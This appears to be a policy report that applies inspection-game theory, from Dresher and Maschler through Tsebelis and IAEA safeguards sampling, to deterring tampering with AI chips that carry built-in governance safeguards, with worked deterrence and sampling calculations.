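# Inspection games and the deterrence of tampering with governed AI chips

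## Governed chips, tampering and the basic deterrence condition

An inspection game is a mathematical model of two parties, one of which has accepted a rule but could gain by breaking it, while the other can look for violations but cannot look everywhere all the time. The model assigns a payoff to every combination of the parties' choices (comply or cheat, inspect or stay away), and it can be used to calculate how frequent and unpredictable inspections must be to remove the gain from cheating. Game theorists built the first of these models in the early 1960s for arms-control agreements, and nuclear safeguards later became a main field of use. Since 2023, a small literature has applied inspection games to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. Several proposals for governing AI would put safeguards into those chips and rely on inspectors to find out whether the owners have disabled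 them.

Chips are a practical target for governance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) observed that anyone can copy data and algorithms around the world, while chips are physical objects that a handful of companies supply and can withhold. Developers of the most capable systems also need many chips, for example more than 100,000 of the H100 processors made by NVIDIA, the market leader. But it is hard to check what chips are used for. A nuclear inspector can tell civilian fuel from weapons material by measuring how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical trace that separates a permitted computation from a prohibited one, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out. The evidence has to come from the chip, and this report uses "governed chip"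 to mean a chip with a built-in safeguard for this purpose.

### Safeguards and ways around them

A location check tests whether a chip is near a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a fresh message, the chip signs it with a private key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond of the message being sent comes from a chip at most about 150 kilometres away. The operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but to make a distant chip seem near, the operator needs a copy of the key in another device close to the server.

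O'Gara and colleagues describe three further kinds. A usage record counts the arithmetic operations a chip performs, so its owner can show a regulator how much computation a training run used. A cluster check establishes which chips are connected to one another and could cap how many are connected, since training a large model takes fast links among thousands of chips. With offline licensing, the chip itself enforces the rule by running only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one such design from the research organisation RAND, in which a chip whose licence has lapsed falls back to 1 percent of its normal performance.

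Tampering means altering a governed chip, physically or logically, so that its safeguard stops working or reports falsely. An attacker with little money can rewrite the firmware on a chip that doesn't check signatures properly. One with more money and skill can jolt the supply voltage while the chip is verifying a licence, or infer a secret key from the chip's power consumption. A laboratory with a focused ion beam, which can add or remove material on a finished chip, can alter the circuits themselves.

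O'Gara and colleagues distinguish four kinds of defence. A tamper-proof design defeats every relevant attacker, regardless of skill or budget. A tamper-resistant design makes attacks too expensive for some attackers but not others. A tamper-respondent design reacts to an intrusion, for instance by erasing its keys. A tamper-evident design lets an inspector notice quickly and cheaply that somebody has attacked the chip, but does not prevent the attack.

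### Why some designers settle for evidence

The most ambitious proposal aims to make chips tamper-proof. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, would seal the AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and the outside world and can read all the data that passes. If anyone breached the enclosure, a self-contained detection system would wipe the keys on both processors and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The enclosure would have to withstand attacks by a highly motivated state. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

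Chip security has mostly protected owners against outsiders, but the likely attacker of a governed chip is its owner, who has the chip in its own building. RAND analysts quoted by Ansari found that the H100's security features serve cloud customers who share a machine and do not protect the processor from physical attack. Much of the existing work on tamper protection deals with smart cards and microcontrollers. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure must let heat out without giving an attacker a way in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) judges the relevant features of current and next-generation chips unlikely to be robust, partly because most designers of high-performance chips seem not to have them tested by leading outside experts. It adds that a flaw discovered late could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements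 About AI Development* (2025) is more hopeful and estimates that tamper-proof chips are one to five years away.

Chips that destroy themselves when tampering is suspected also cause continuing losses, because false alerts destroy healthy chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alerts add up across a cluster of thousands, even if they are rare for any one chip. If one chip in 10,000 raises a false alert each day, an operator with 10,000 chips loses about one healthy chip a day.

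Ansari proposes requiring less of the hardware. He expects commercial firms to attack mainly through software, which signed firmware with a properly enforced start-up check can in principle stop. Well-funded groups outside government could manage selective physical attacks. A state with a failure-analysis laboratory could probably defeat any single chip, but it would have to work on each one individually, which would be ruinously slow and expensive for thousands of chips. The hardware therefore needs to make cheating more expensive than compliance for firms and groups, and to show marks of tampering that an inspector can find when the attacker is a state. Ansari compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states are not diverting nuclear material but cannot physically stop them. The argument depends on attackers having to work chip by chip. Ansari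 notes one exception, a backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing, which would spread through a whole production run and presumably leave no broken seals for an inspector to find.

### What exists in late 2026

Most of this is still at the proposal stage. Ansari's April 2026 survey rates the readiness of twenty mechanisms, based on published documents rather than tests. Physical inspection of data centres is usable now. Software location checks need engineering but no new science. On-chip metering and hardware off-switches still need research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for their development and another 4 years for wide deployment.

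The closest commercial equivalent to a governed chip is probably a GPU enrolled in Fleet Intelligence, an NVIDIA monitoring service. A software agent on the host computer collects measurements from each processor, the processor signs them with a certificate rooted in its own hardware, and a remote service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA says these integrity checks run daily or on demand and work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the older H100. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its processors to use the service, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. NVIDIA said the requirement would cover more than 100,000 processors.

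Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that nobody outside the company has checked that figure and that the announcement gave no start date. It also cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks of this type are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Such checks cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart, and they do not show who is using a chip.

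The United States may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location or inventory mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress still had to pass. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the department a year to impose the requirement, accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one way to comply, and provides for reports to the government when there is evidence of tampering. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially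 infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a congressman who co-sponsors the bill says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could do it.

### The deterrence threshold

Evidence of tampering on a chip deters tampering only if someone might inspect the chip and finding the evidence would lead to a penalty. Inspection games model both conditions mathematically. The operator is the firm or state that holds the chips. The inspector is the party that checks them, such as a regulator, an accredited auditor, an international body or a rival state. We assume for now that the inspector carries out whatever policy it announces, though the first inspection games were used to study whether it would want to.

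Take the payoff of an operator who complies as zero. An operator who tampers and escapes detection gains G, which might be the value of a forbidden training run or of chips resold to a forbidden buyer. An operator whom the inspector catches loses S, the sanction, meaning everything it loses compared with having complied: fines, confiscated chips, cancelled supply, lost reputation. Write p for the detection probability, the chance that the inspector finds a given act of tampering over a stated period. The tamperer then expects

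(1 − p) × G − p × S.

Tampering does not pay when this is zero or less. Moving the terms in p to one side gives G ≤ p × (G + S), and so

p ≥ G / (G + S).

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold. It depends only on the ratio of sanction to gain, since G / (G + S) equals 1 / (1 + S/G). The threshold is a 50% chance of detection when the sanction equals the gain, and 20% when the sanction is four times the gain.

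S is the operator's loss compared with compliance, which can be smaller than the fine. If a caught operator pays a fine F but keeps the gain G from tampering, it loses only F − G. A fine equal to the gain therefore makes S = 0 and raises the threshold to 100 percent.

The detection probability has two parts. An inspector must first examine the altered chip, with probability q, and the examination must then reveal the alteration, with a probability s known as the sensitivity. For one altered chip that the inspector examines at most once in the period,

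p = q × s.

Since q cannot exceed 1, p cannot exceed the sensitivity s. If s is below the threshold, even examining every chip will not deter cheating. Repeating the examination helps only if each attempt has an independent chance of success; a method that cannot detect a particular alteration will miss it every time. Daily checks by a tool like Fleet Intelligence bring q close to 1 for enrolled chips, but deterrence still depends on s, which differs for each kind of cheating. For example, a location check accurate to 20 miles has a sensitivity near zero against a move to a building across town.

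### An invented operator with 10,000 chips

In a hypothetical example, an operator holds 10,000 governed chips. It would gain G = 10 by tampering undetected and lose S = 40 if the inspector caught it, in units of, say, a million dollars. The threshold detection probability is 10 / (10 + 40), or 20 percent. At 19 percent, the operator expects to gain 0.81 × 10 − 0.19 × 40 = 0.5 from tampering, so it has a small reason to cheat. At 25 percent, it expects to lose 2.5.

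Now suppose the scheme needs only one altered chip, which is the hardest case for the inspector, and the inspector picks chips at random. The table shows how many chips the inspector must examine in the period, for three sizes of sanction and two levels of sensitivity.

| Sanction S | Deterrence threshold | Chips to examine, sensitivity 80% | Chips to examine, sensitivity 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (halved) | 33.3% | 4,167 | impossible |
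| 40 | 20% | 2,500 | 6,667 |
| 80 (doubled) | 11.1% | 1,389 | 3,704 |

Halving the sanction raises the threshold by 13 points, and doubling it lowers the threshold by 9. Each further reduction requires a larger increase in the sanction. A threshold of 5 percent requires a sanction of 190, and a threshold of 1 percent requires 990. In the cell marked impossible, even an inspector who examined all 10,000 chips would find the altered one only 30 percent of the time, below the required 33.3 percent.

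### Three assumptions

The formula requires a known gain, but in practice the operator knows the gain far better than the inspector does. O'Gara and colleagues expect that covert evasion could bring large economic or military advantages. A detection probability of 20 percent deters the hypothetical operator only if its gain is 10 or less. If the true gain is 40, the threshold is 50 percent. Raising the detection probability to 30 percent provides some margin, deterring gains up to about 17 with the same sanction.

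It also assumes that detection always leads to the sanction. Let r be the chance that a detected operator is punished, and suppose that an unpunished operator keeps its gain. The threshold becomes G / (r × (G + S)). With r at one half, the invented operator's threshold doubles to 40 percent, and with r below 20 percent, even certain detection does not deter it. Current arrangements for punishing violations are weak. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that NVIDIA had disclosed no enforcement procedure and no penalty for cloud companies that fail to comply with its new requirement.

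Finally, the formula assumes that the operator weighs expected values and wants to avoid being caught. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a distinction between covertly adversarial settings, in which attackers will spend heavily but want to avoid discovery, and openly adversarial ones, in which they do not care who finds out. For an operator in an openly adversarial setting, S is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100 percent. Petrie and colleagues argue for enforcement inside the chip with such cases in mind, namely terrorist organisations indifferent to punishment and states powerful enough to resist it. Even an operator who fears discovery may not weigh expected values. A firm that a sanction would bankrupt may comply even when the probability of detection is well below the threshold, and a state that believes it is about to lose an AI race may tamper even when the probability is well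 above it.

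## 1962–1990: the first inspection games and the value of commitment

In 1962, game theorists began to study how an inspector with only a few inspections should spread them over time. In 1966, they turned to whether the inspector would keep paying for inspections once operators comply. Neither question can be answered from the deterrence threshold alone, which sets only how likely detection must be.

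### A few inspections over many periods

The earliest of these games appears in a RAND memorandum, Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). Dresher considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as the products of a factory whose military output a treaty limits, or earth tremors that could be banned nuclear tests. Ordinary sampling assumes that defects occur at random, but Dresher assumed that the inspected party might tamper with the batch to make detection less likely. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) likewise excludes quality control from the field because it involves no strategic adversary.

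In the game, the inspector has m inspections to spread over n periods, with m smaller than n. For AI chips, a period might be a month and an inspection a visit to a data centre. The operator may violate the rule at most once. It sees each inspection as it happens, so it always knows how many are left. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period but cannot detect an earlier one. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 if a violation succeeds, and 0 if the operator complies throughout.

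Dresher solved the game recursively. If the game continues after the first period, the rest is a smaller game of the same kind, with n − 1 periods and either m or m − 1 inspections. If no inspections are left, the operator violates safely and the inspector gets −1, and if there is an inspection for every remaining period, the operator complies and the inspector gets 0. Every larger game can be solved from the smaller ones.

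The simplest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. The table gives the inspector's payoff for each combination of choices in the first period.

| | Operator complies in period 1 | Operator violates in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects in period 1 | −1 (period 2 is unguarded) | +1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 (period 2 is guarded) | −1 |

If the inspector always inspects first, the operator waits and violates in period 2. If the inspector always waits, the operator violates at once. The inspector therefore needs a mixed strategy, choosing at random with set probabilities. Let q be the probability of inspecting in period 1. Against an operator who complies at first, the inspector expects −q. Against one who violates at once, it expects q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. The inspector's best q makes these equal, so that neither course is better for the operator:

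−q = 2q − 1, which gives q = 1/3.

The value of the game, the inspector's expected payoff when both sides play their best strategies, is −1/3. The operator's best strategy is to violate in period 1 with probability 1/3. The inspector saves its visit for later with probability 2/3 because an early visit leaves the rest of the game uninspected.

von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a solution for any number of periods and inspections. Let b be the sanction divided by the gain, and let C(n, i) be the number of ways to choose i things from n. Define W(n, m) as the sum of C(n, i) × b^(m − i) for i from 0 to m. With the gain from a successful violation set at 1, the value of the game and the probability of inspecting in the first period are

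value = −C(n − 1, m) / W(n, m)

q = W(n − 1, m − 1) / W(n, m).

For two periods, one inspection and b = 1, W(2, 1) is 3, and the formulas return −1/3 and 1/3 as before.

The hypothetical operator with 10,000 chips gains 10 from undetected tampering and loses 40 if caught, so b = 4. If the inspector can make three visits in twelve months, then W(12, 3) = 64 + 192 + 264 + 220 = 740 and C(11, 3) = 165. The operator expects to gain 10 × 165/740, or about 2.2. The inspector visits in the first month with probability 115/740, or 15.5 percent, which is below the 20 percent deterrence threshold.

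The shortfall arises because the number of visits is fixed, so an operator can comply until all three have been used and then tamper safely. The chance that the visits run out before the last month is also 165/740, or 22 percent, so waiting has an expected gain of 2.2 units too. With six visits a year, the operator's expected gain falls to 0.08 units, but it stays above zero as long as there are fewer visits than months.

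Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomising device. In the chip example, a separate random draw each month with a 20 percent chance of a visit would remove the operator's gain. This would average 2.4 visits a year, fewer than the three that fail to deter. But the inspector would need enough staff for the one year in five when it had to make more than three visits.

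Von Stengel also let the operator violate several times, with a different reward for each success. The inspector's best strategy does not depend on how many violations the operator plans, as long as the penalty for each is proportional to its reward. An inspector can therefore follow this strategy without knowing what happened in months without an inspection. This matters for chips because their operators will not report undetected violations.

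Dresher's rules best fit tampering that leaves no trace. An operator might, for example, load altered firmware for a month and then restore the original. But a broken seal stays broken, so a visit in December could reveal tampering from January. For violations like this, the game overstates the operator's chance of escaping detection, though a late discovery may be of little use to the inspector.

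### When inspections cost money

Dresher's inspector does best when it catches a violation, whereas a chip regulator would presumably prefer no tampering at all. In his foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger, the game theorist Akira Okada explains that questions about deterrence call for games that are not zero-sum, with payoffs that reflect the political stakes for each side. Such games go back to a 1966 paper by the mathematician Michael Maschler, which according to von Stengel was the first to assume that both sides prefer compliance to a caught violation.

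In a one-period game, an inspection costs the inspector c, and undetected tampering causes it a loss L. An inspection finds tampering with probability s, the sensitivity. For simplicity, one visit covers the whole site, and tampering does the inspector no harm if it is caught.

| | Operator complies | Operator tampers |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | Operator 0, inspector −c | Operator (1 − s)G − sS, inspector −c − (1 − s)L |
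| Inspector stays away | Operator 0, inspector 0 | Operator G, inspector −L |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the operator complies, and the inspector then prefers to save its money. If the inspector never inspects, the operator tampers, and the inspector wants to inspect again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, both sides choose at random between their two options.

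Let q be the probability of an inspection and t the probability of tampering. An operator who tampers expects G − q × s × (G + S), and compliance gives zero. The operator is willing to mix only if the two are equal, so

q = G / (s × (G + S)).

An inspection costs c and reduces the inspector's expected loss from tampering by t × s × L. The inspector is willing to mix only if these are equal, so

t = c / (s × L).

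With G = 10, S = 40, s = 0.8, c = 1 and L = 50, the inspector inspects 25 percent of the time and the operator tampers 2.5 percent of the time. The detection probability is 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 percent, which is exactly the deterrence threshold. The inspector loses an average of 1.25 units per period, 0.25 from inspections and 1.00 from the tampering it misses.

The mixed equilibrium exists only if s × L exceeds c and s × (G + S) exceeds G. If inspecting costs more than it can save, the inspector never inspects and the operator always tampers. If the sanction is too small for the sensitivity (below 2.5 in the example), the operator tampers even when it is sure of an inspection.

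Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, shows that the same proportions can arise without any operator randomizing, in a large population whose members switch to whichever action has been working better. On this reading, about one operator in forty is tampering at any time.

### Tsebelis and the size of the penalty

The formula for t contains neither G nor S, so in this equilibrium the operator's gain and sanction affect only how often the inspector inspects, not how often the operator tampers.

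In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1990) argues that larger penalties do not reduce crime, because the police respond to what offenders do. His example is a driver deciding whether to speed. The usual analysis assumes a fixed probability that the police are nearby and concludes that a larger fine means less speeding. Tsebelis calls this the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who thought he was alone on his island. If a larger fine reduces speeding, the police have less reason to patrol, and as patrols thin out speeding returns to its old level.

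In the chip example, doubling the sanction from 40 to 80 reduces the equilibrium inspection rate from 25 to 13.9 percent but leaves the tampering rate at 2.5 percent. Rewarding compliance has the same effect, because it also changes only the operator's payoffs. The tampering rate depends on the inspector's payoffs. If an inspection cost 0.1 instead of 1, the tampering rate would fall to 0.25 percent. Tsebelis therefore advises changing the monitoring agency's incentives if the aim is fewer violations.

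He applied the argument to regulated industries, where regulators prefer to relax when firms conform, and to economic sanctions between countries. He argued that if a sanction costs its target more than the target gains from misbehaving, a larger sanction will not change the target's behaviour in equilibrium. If the sanction costs less than that gain, the target always misbehaves.

Tsebelis accepted that higher penalties may reduce violations in the short run, until the police notice and adjust. How long the reduction lasts depends on the inspector. If the sanction doubled while a regulator's budget kept its inspection rate at 25 percent for five years, the operator in the example would expect to lose 8 units by tampering, and would comply for all five years.

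As empirical support, Tsebelis cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, who found the evidence too weak to confirm that penalties deter. That finding only weakly supports the claim that penalties have no effect. Tsebelis observed that legislators may toughen penalties when crime rises, which would hide a deterrent effect in the statistics.

### Objections to the penalty result

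Tsebelis's claim attracted many replies. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, accepted that his broader critique of policy analysis had withstood the commentaries, and examined the claim about payoffs further. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, answered his critics with two more models, one in which neither side knew the other's payoffs exactly and one in which both sides had more than two strategies. In both models, changes in penalties still affected only the police.

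A more damaging objection is that the result assumes a sanction does not affect the inspector's payoffs. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, a 2016 working paper on tax evasion, calls the result misleading because the players' payoffs are not independent. Tax authorities collect the fines they impose, so a larger fine also gives them more reason to audit.

The one-period game can show the effect if the inspector receives an amount R whenever it catches tampering, perhaps from fines or confiscated chips. The equilibrium tampering rate becomes c / (s × (L + R)). If R is 40, the rate falls from 2.5 to 1.4 percent, and a larger fine reduces it further. But sanctions against a large state usually hurt the country that imposes them. If catching tampering costs the inspector K, the rate is c / (s × (L − K)), and with K = 25 it doubles from 2.5 to 5 percent. A harsher sanction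 could then increase tampering, because the inspector gains less from discovering it.

*Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilt Tsebelis's game using findings from criminal justice studies, mostly British, and concluded that severity may affect offending after all. It also found harsher punishment a less certain way to reduce offending than crime prevention initiatives that give law-abiding people incentives.

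The gain from tampering can also change with the sanction. *A Fine Is a Price* points out that a harsher punishment may drive some offenders out and so raise the returns to crime for those who remain. For smuggled AI chips, a larger sanction might reduce supply and push up the black-market price. In the game without commitment, the higher price would raise the inspection rate and leave the tampering rate unchanged, but it would weaken deterrence if the inspector had fixed its inspection rate.

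These objections do not change the basic mechanism, in which an inspector who is free to relax will do so when violations fall. The remaining question is whether the inspector must have that freedom.

### Maschler's answer

Maschler had dealt with this in 1966, more than twenty years before Tsebelis's articles. His inspector announces its mixed strategy in advance and keeps to it, a policy known in the literature as inspector leadership and here as commitment. Von Stengel describes the device as a roulette wheel that decides in each period whether an inspection takes place. The operator can verify the probability of an inspection but does not know the result of the spin.

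In the one-period example, if the inspector commits to inspecting 26 percent of the time, a tamperer's expected payoff is 10 − 0.26 × 0.8 × 50, or −0.4, so the operator complies. At exactly 25 percent the operator would be indifferent, but a very slightly higher rate is enough to make it comply. The inspector's loss is therefore effectively the cost of inspecting 25 percent of the time, which is 0.25 per period, compared with 1.25 without commitment. It inspects as often as it did without commitment but no longer loses 1.00 per period to undetected tampering.

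The table compares the two cases for the three sanctions used earlier.

| Sanction S | Inspection rate | Tampering rate without commitment | Inspector's loss without commitment | Inspector's loss with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.7% | 2.5% | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 25% | 2.5% | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 13.9% | 2.5% | 1.25 | 0.14 |

Without commitment, a larger sanction does not help the inspector, who saves money on inspections but loses the same amount to additional undetected tampering. With commitment, tampering is zero in every row, and a larger sanction reduces spending on inspections.

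Commitment also helps in Dresher's game. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, the sanction equals the operator's gain from a violation, and the inspector loses half as much from a caught violation as from a successful one. Von Stengel's formulas give the inspector an expected loss of 2/3 without commitment and 1/3 with it. The probability of inspecting in the first period is 1/3 either way, but with commitment the operator complies while an inspection remains and violates only if the inspector has used it.

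The inspector is better placed than the operator to commit to a strategy publicly. As von Stengel notes, an operator who has agreed to a rule cannot announce that it will break the rule 2.5 percent of the time. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, likewise consider it reasonable in arms control to let only the inspector announce its strategy. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir conclude in their 1995 survey, *Inspection Games*, that leadership applies naturally to these games.

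An inspector who is unsure of the operator's gain can also commit to a higher inspection rate as a margin for error. At a rate of 37.5 percent, the detection probability rises to 30 percent and the inspector loses 0.375 per period, which is still less than a third of the loss without commitment.

### Keeping the promise when everyone complies

When a commitment to inspect succeeds, every operator complies and inspections find nothing, so the inspector could save the inspection cost c by not inspecting. Von Stengel acknowledges that the inspector needs the power to commit, since it would otherwise not inspect an operator who complies.

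Tsebelis considered an inspector who moves first and reached the opposite conclusion to Maschler. If the police choose an enforcement rate above the equilibrium, he wrote, the public will stop violating the law and the police will want to reduce enforcement. He therefore ruled out any higher rate. His argument holds if the police can revise their rate whenever they like, while Maschler's holds if the inspector can't. Which one applies to a chip inspectorate depends on its institutions, and there are several ways to commit it to a rate.

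An inspector can commit to its procedures by publishing them. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, assume that the inspector tells the operator its safeguards procedures in advance, and conclude that under reasonable assumptions the operator then complies. But publication does not stop an inspector from quietly skipping visits. A public random draw makes that harder, because everyone can see when a visit is due and whether it took place.

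A long-lived inspector may also want to protect its reputation. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, models a single inspector with a long horizon facing a population of short-sighted would-be criminals. The chip example roughly illustrates the incentive. Skipping a visit that the public draw calls for saves the inspector 1 unit. If operators notice and stop believing the announcement, the inspector returns to the equilibrium without commitment and loses an extra 1.00 in every later period. An inspector that gives the next period at least half the weight of the present one, and discounts later periods at the same rate, has no reason to skip. This incentive to keep its commitment disappears if operators cannot tell that it skipped a visit.

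Paying for inspections in advance can also commit a regulator to carrying them out. Dresher's inspector has a fixed number of inspections and gains nothing by leaving them unused. A regulator with salaried inspectors and an annual quota is in a similar position, though it needs to keep operators from tracking how many inspections remain. Paying inspectors for each completed visit rather than for each violation found would also remove their incentive to inspect less when compliance is high.

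Automated checks reduce the need for commitment. The daily integrity checks in NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service presumably cost very little, so switching them off would save little. Even an inspector that could not commit to running them would run them often, and the equilibrium tampering rate c / (s × L) would be close to zero for any alteration the checks can reliably detect. For other alterations, the inspector still has to pay for visits and convince operators that it will make them.

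### Becker's trade between detection and severity

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a government could spend less on policing and keep the expected punishment for a crime constant by making punishment rarer and harsher. This saves real resources because catching offenders uses them up, while a fine mostly moves money from one party to another.

In the chip example, raising the sanction from 40 to 190 lets the inspector cut its inspection rate from 25 to 6.25 percent, and raising it to 990 allows a rate of 1.25 percent. The expected cost of inspections falls from 0.25 to 0.0625 and then to 0.0125 per period, so the first increase of 150 saves 0.1875 and the second increase of 800 saves only 0.05.

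Becker's trade depends on commitment because it assumes the government sets the probability of detection. If the inspector can relax at will, Tsebelis's result applies, and the harsher sanction reduces inspections without reducing tampering. Tsebelis still sees a use for severity, since an organisation's leaders may raise penalties simply to spend less on monitoring.

Large penalties have other limits, even when the inspector keeps its word. A company worth 100 cannot lose 990, so the effective sanction is the smaller of the stated penalty and what the operator has to lose. Courts and governments may also hesitate to impose an extreme penalty. If their reluctance to impose a sanction of 990 cut the chance of punishment after detection to one in ten, the threshold would rise from 1 percent back to 10 percent. An innocent operator punished because of a false alarm would also face the same ruinous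 loss as a guilty one.

Uniformly harsh penalties can encourage larger violations. An operator who would lose everything for altering one chip risks no more by altering a thousand, unless larger violations are easier to detect. An inspector can partly correct for this by inspecting more thoroughly where it sees signs of larger-scale tampering.

Very low inspection rates are also hard to distinguish from none. If a period is three months, a 1.25 percent inspection rate means one visit every twenty years on average. Unless the random draws were public, an operator who saw no inspector for a decade could not tell whether the inspector was keeping its promise.

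## 1968–1990: nuclear safeguards, sampling and false alarms

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. The agency had to decide how much missing material it should be able to detect, how soon and with what probability. Maschler's model assumes the inspector knows what the operator stands to gain and lose, but the IAEA had to make these decisions without being able to measure how much any government wanted a bomb. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament*, trace a second phase of inspection games, from 1968 to about 1985, to the IAEA's work. In this phase, theorists had to add the statistics of sampling and measurement error to their models.

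### From the treaty to four numbers

The IAEA published its model for agreements with these states as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Under paragraph 28, the agency aims for "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material and deterrence of diversion "by the risk of early detection". Diversion here means taking material out of peaceful use, whether for weapons or "for purposes unknown". An early article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* called this phrase very important in practice, presumably because inspectors who find plutonium missing do not have to show where it went. A rule against chip tampering could likewise treat a broken enclosure as a violation, whatever the operator did with the chip.

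To plan inspections, the IAEA needed four numbers: the amount of material that counts as significant, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the acceptable rate of false alarms. It presented a provisional set to its Board of Governors in its safeguards report for 1977. In a booklet from the early 1980s, it conceded that the numbers could not be derived from any physical or technical axiom and that choosing them was partly a matter of policy.

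A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further. These amounts allow for manufacturing losses, so they are larger than the minimum needed for a chain reaction.

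The significant quantity is the best-known example of a goal quantity, the smallest violation that an inspector designs its inspections to find, but the goal at a particular site can differ from it. At research reactors, where inspectors could count the fuel assemblies, the IAEA's goal was to notice one missing assembly, which normally held at most 400 grams of highly enriched uranium. At a few plants that processed low-enriched uranium in bulk, the IAEA had to raise the goal to as many as five significant quantities because of measurement error.

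The IAEA based its timeliness goals on conversion time, the time a well-prepared state would need to turn diverted material into bomb components. It estimated seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel and about a year for low-enriched uranium. The agency aimed to detect a diversion within a similar time. But a full inventory required a plant to stop and clean out its equipment, which often took longer than ten days, so a plant that relied on inventories alone to meet the shortest target would have had no time left for production. The IAEA therefore set a goal of two to three weeks for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and relied on seals, cameras and partial inventories between full ones.

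Two editions of the agency's glossary, the IAEA's of 2001 and the IAEA's current *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), show how the numbers changed.

| | Early 1980s | 2001 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity of plutonium | 8 kg | 8 kg | 8 kg |
| Significant quantity of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 25 kg | 25 kg | 25 kg |
| Time to detect diversion of unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 2–3 weeks | 1 month | No uniform goal |
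| Target detection probability | 90–95% | 90% (high) or 20% (low) | 90% (high), 50% (medium) or 20% (low) |
| False-alarm probability | Under 5% | 5% or less | Very small, such as 1% |

The significant quantities and estimated conversion times still apply. The 2001 timeliness goals, which were one month, three months or one year depending on the material, no longer serve as a general rule, and the 2022 edition has no entry for them among its safeguards concepts. The IAEA now estimates how much time is available to detect each step a particular state could take to obtain a significant quantity.

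The IAEA wrote its Safeguards Criteria between 1988 and 1995 to prescribe how often and how thoroughly inspectors should check each type of facility. It now draws up separate approaches for individual states, each with its own targets, and uses the Criteria mainly for states without one.

The IAEA's "low" level of 20 percent equals the deterrence threshold of the hypothetical operator with 10,000 chips only by coincidence, since the agency did not derive its levels from anyone's gains or sanctions.

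### How many chips to check

An inspector can reach a chosen detection probability without examining every item. Suppose an operator holds N chips and has altered d of them. The inspector examines n chips chosen at random, and for now we assume it recognises every altered chip it examines. This is attribute sampling, in which each examined item passes or fails. The IAEA gives checking a seal as an example.

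The chance that any one altered chip escapes the sample is 1 − n/N. The inspector misses the tampering only if all d altered chips escape, and the probability of that, written β in the literature, is approximately

β = (1 − n/N)^d.

Taking the d-th root and solving for n gives

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d)).

The formula treats the altered chips' chances of being sampled as independent, but when one altered chip is left out of the sample, the others are slightly more likely to be in it. The true chance of a miss is therefore a little lower than β, so the formula is conservative.

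The table applies it to 10,000 chips.

| Number of altered chips | Checks for 20% detection | Checks for 50% detection | Checks for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| 10 | 221 | 670 | 2,057 |
| 100 | 22 | 69 | 228 |

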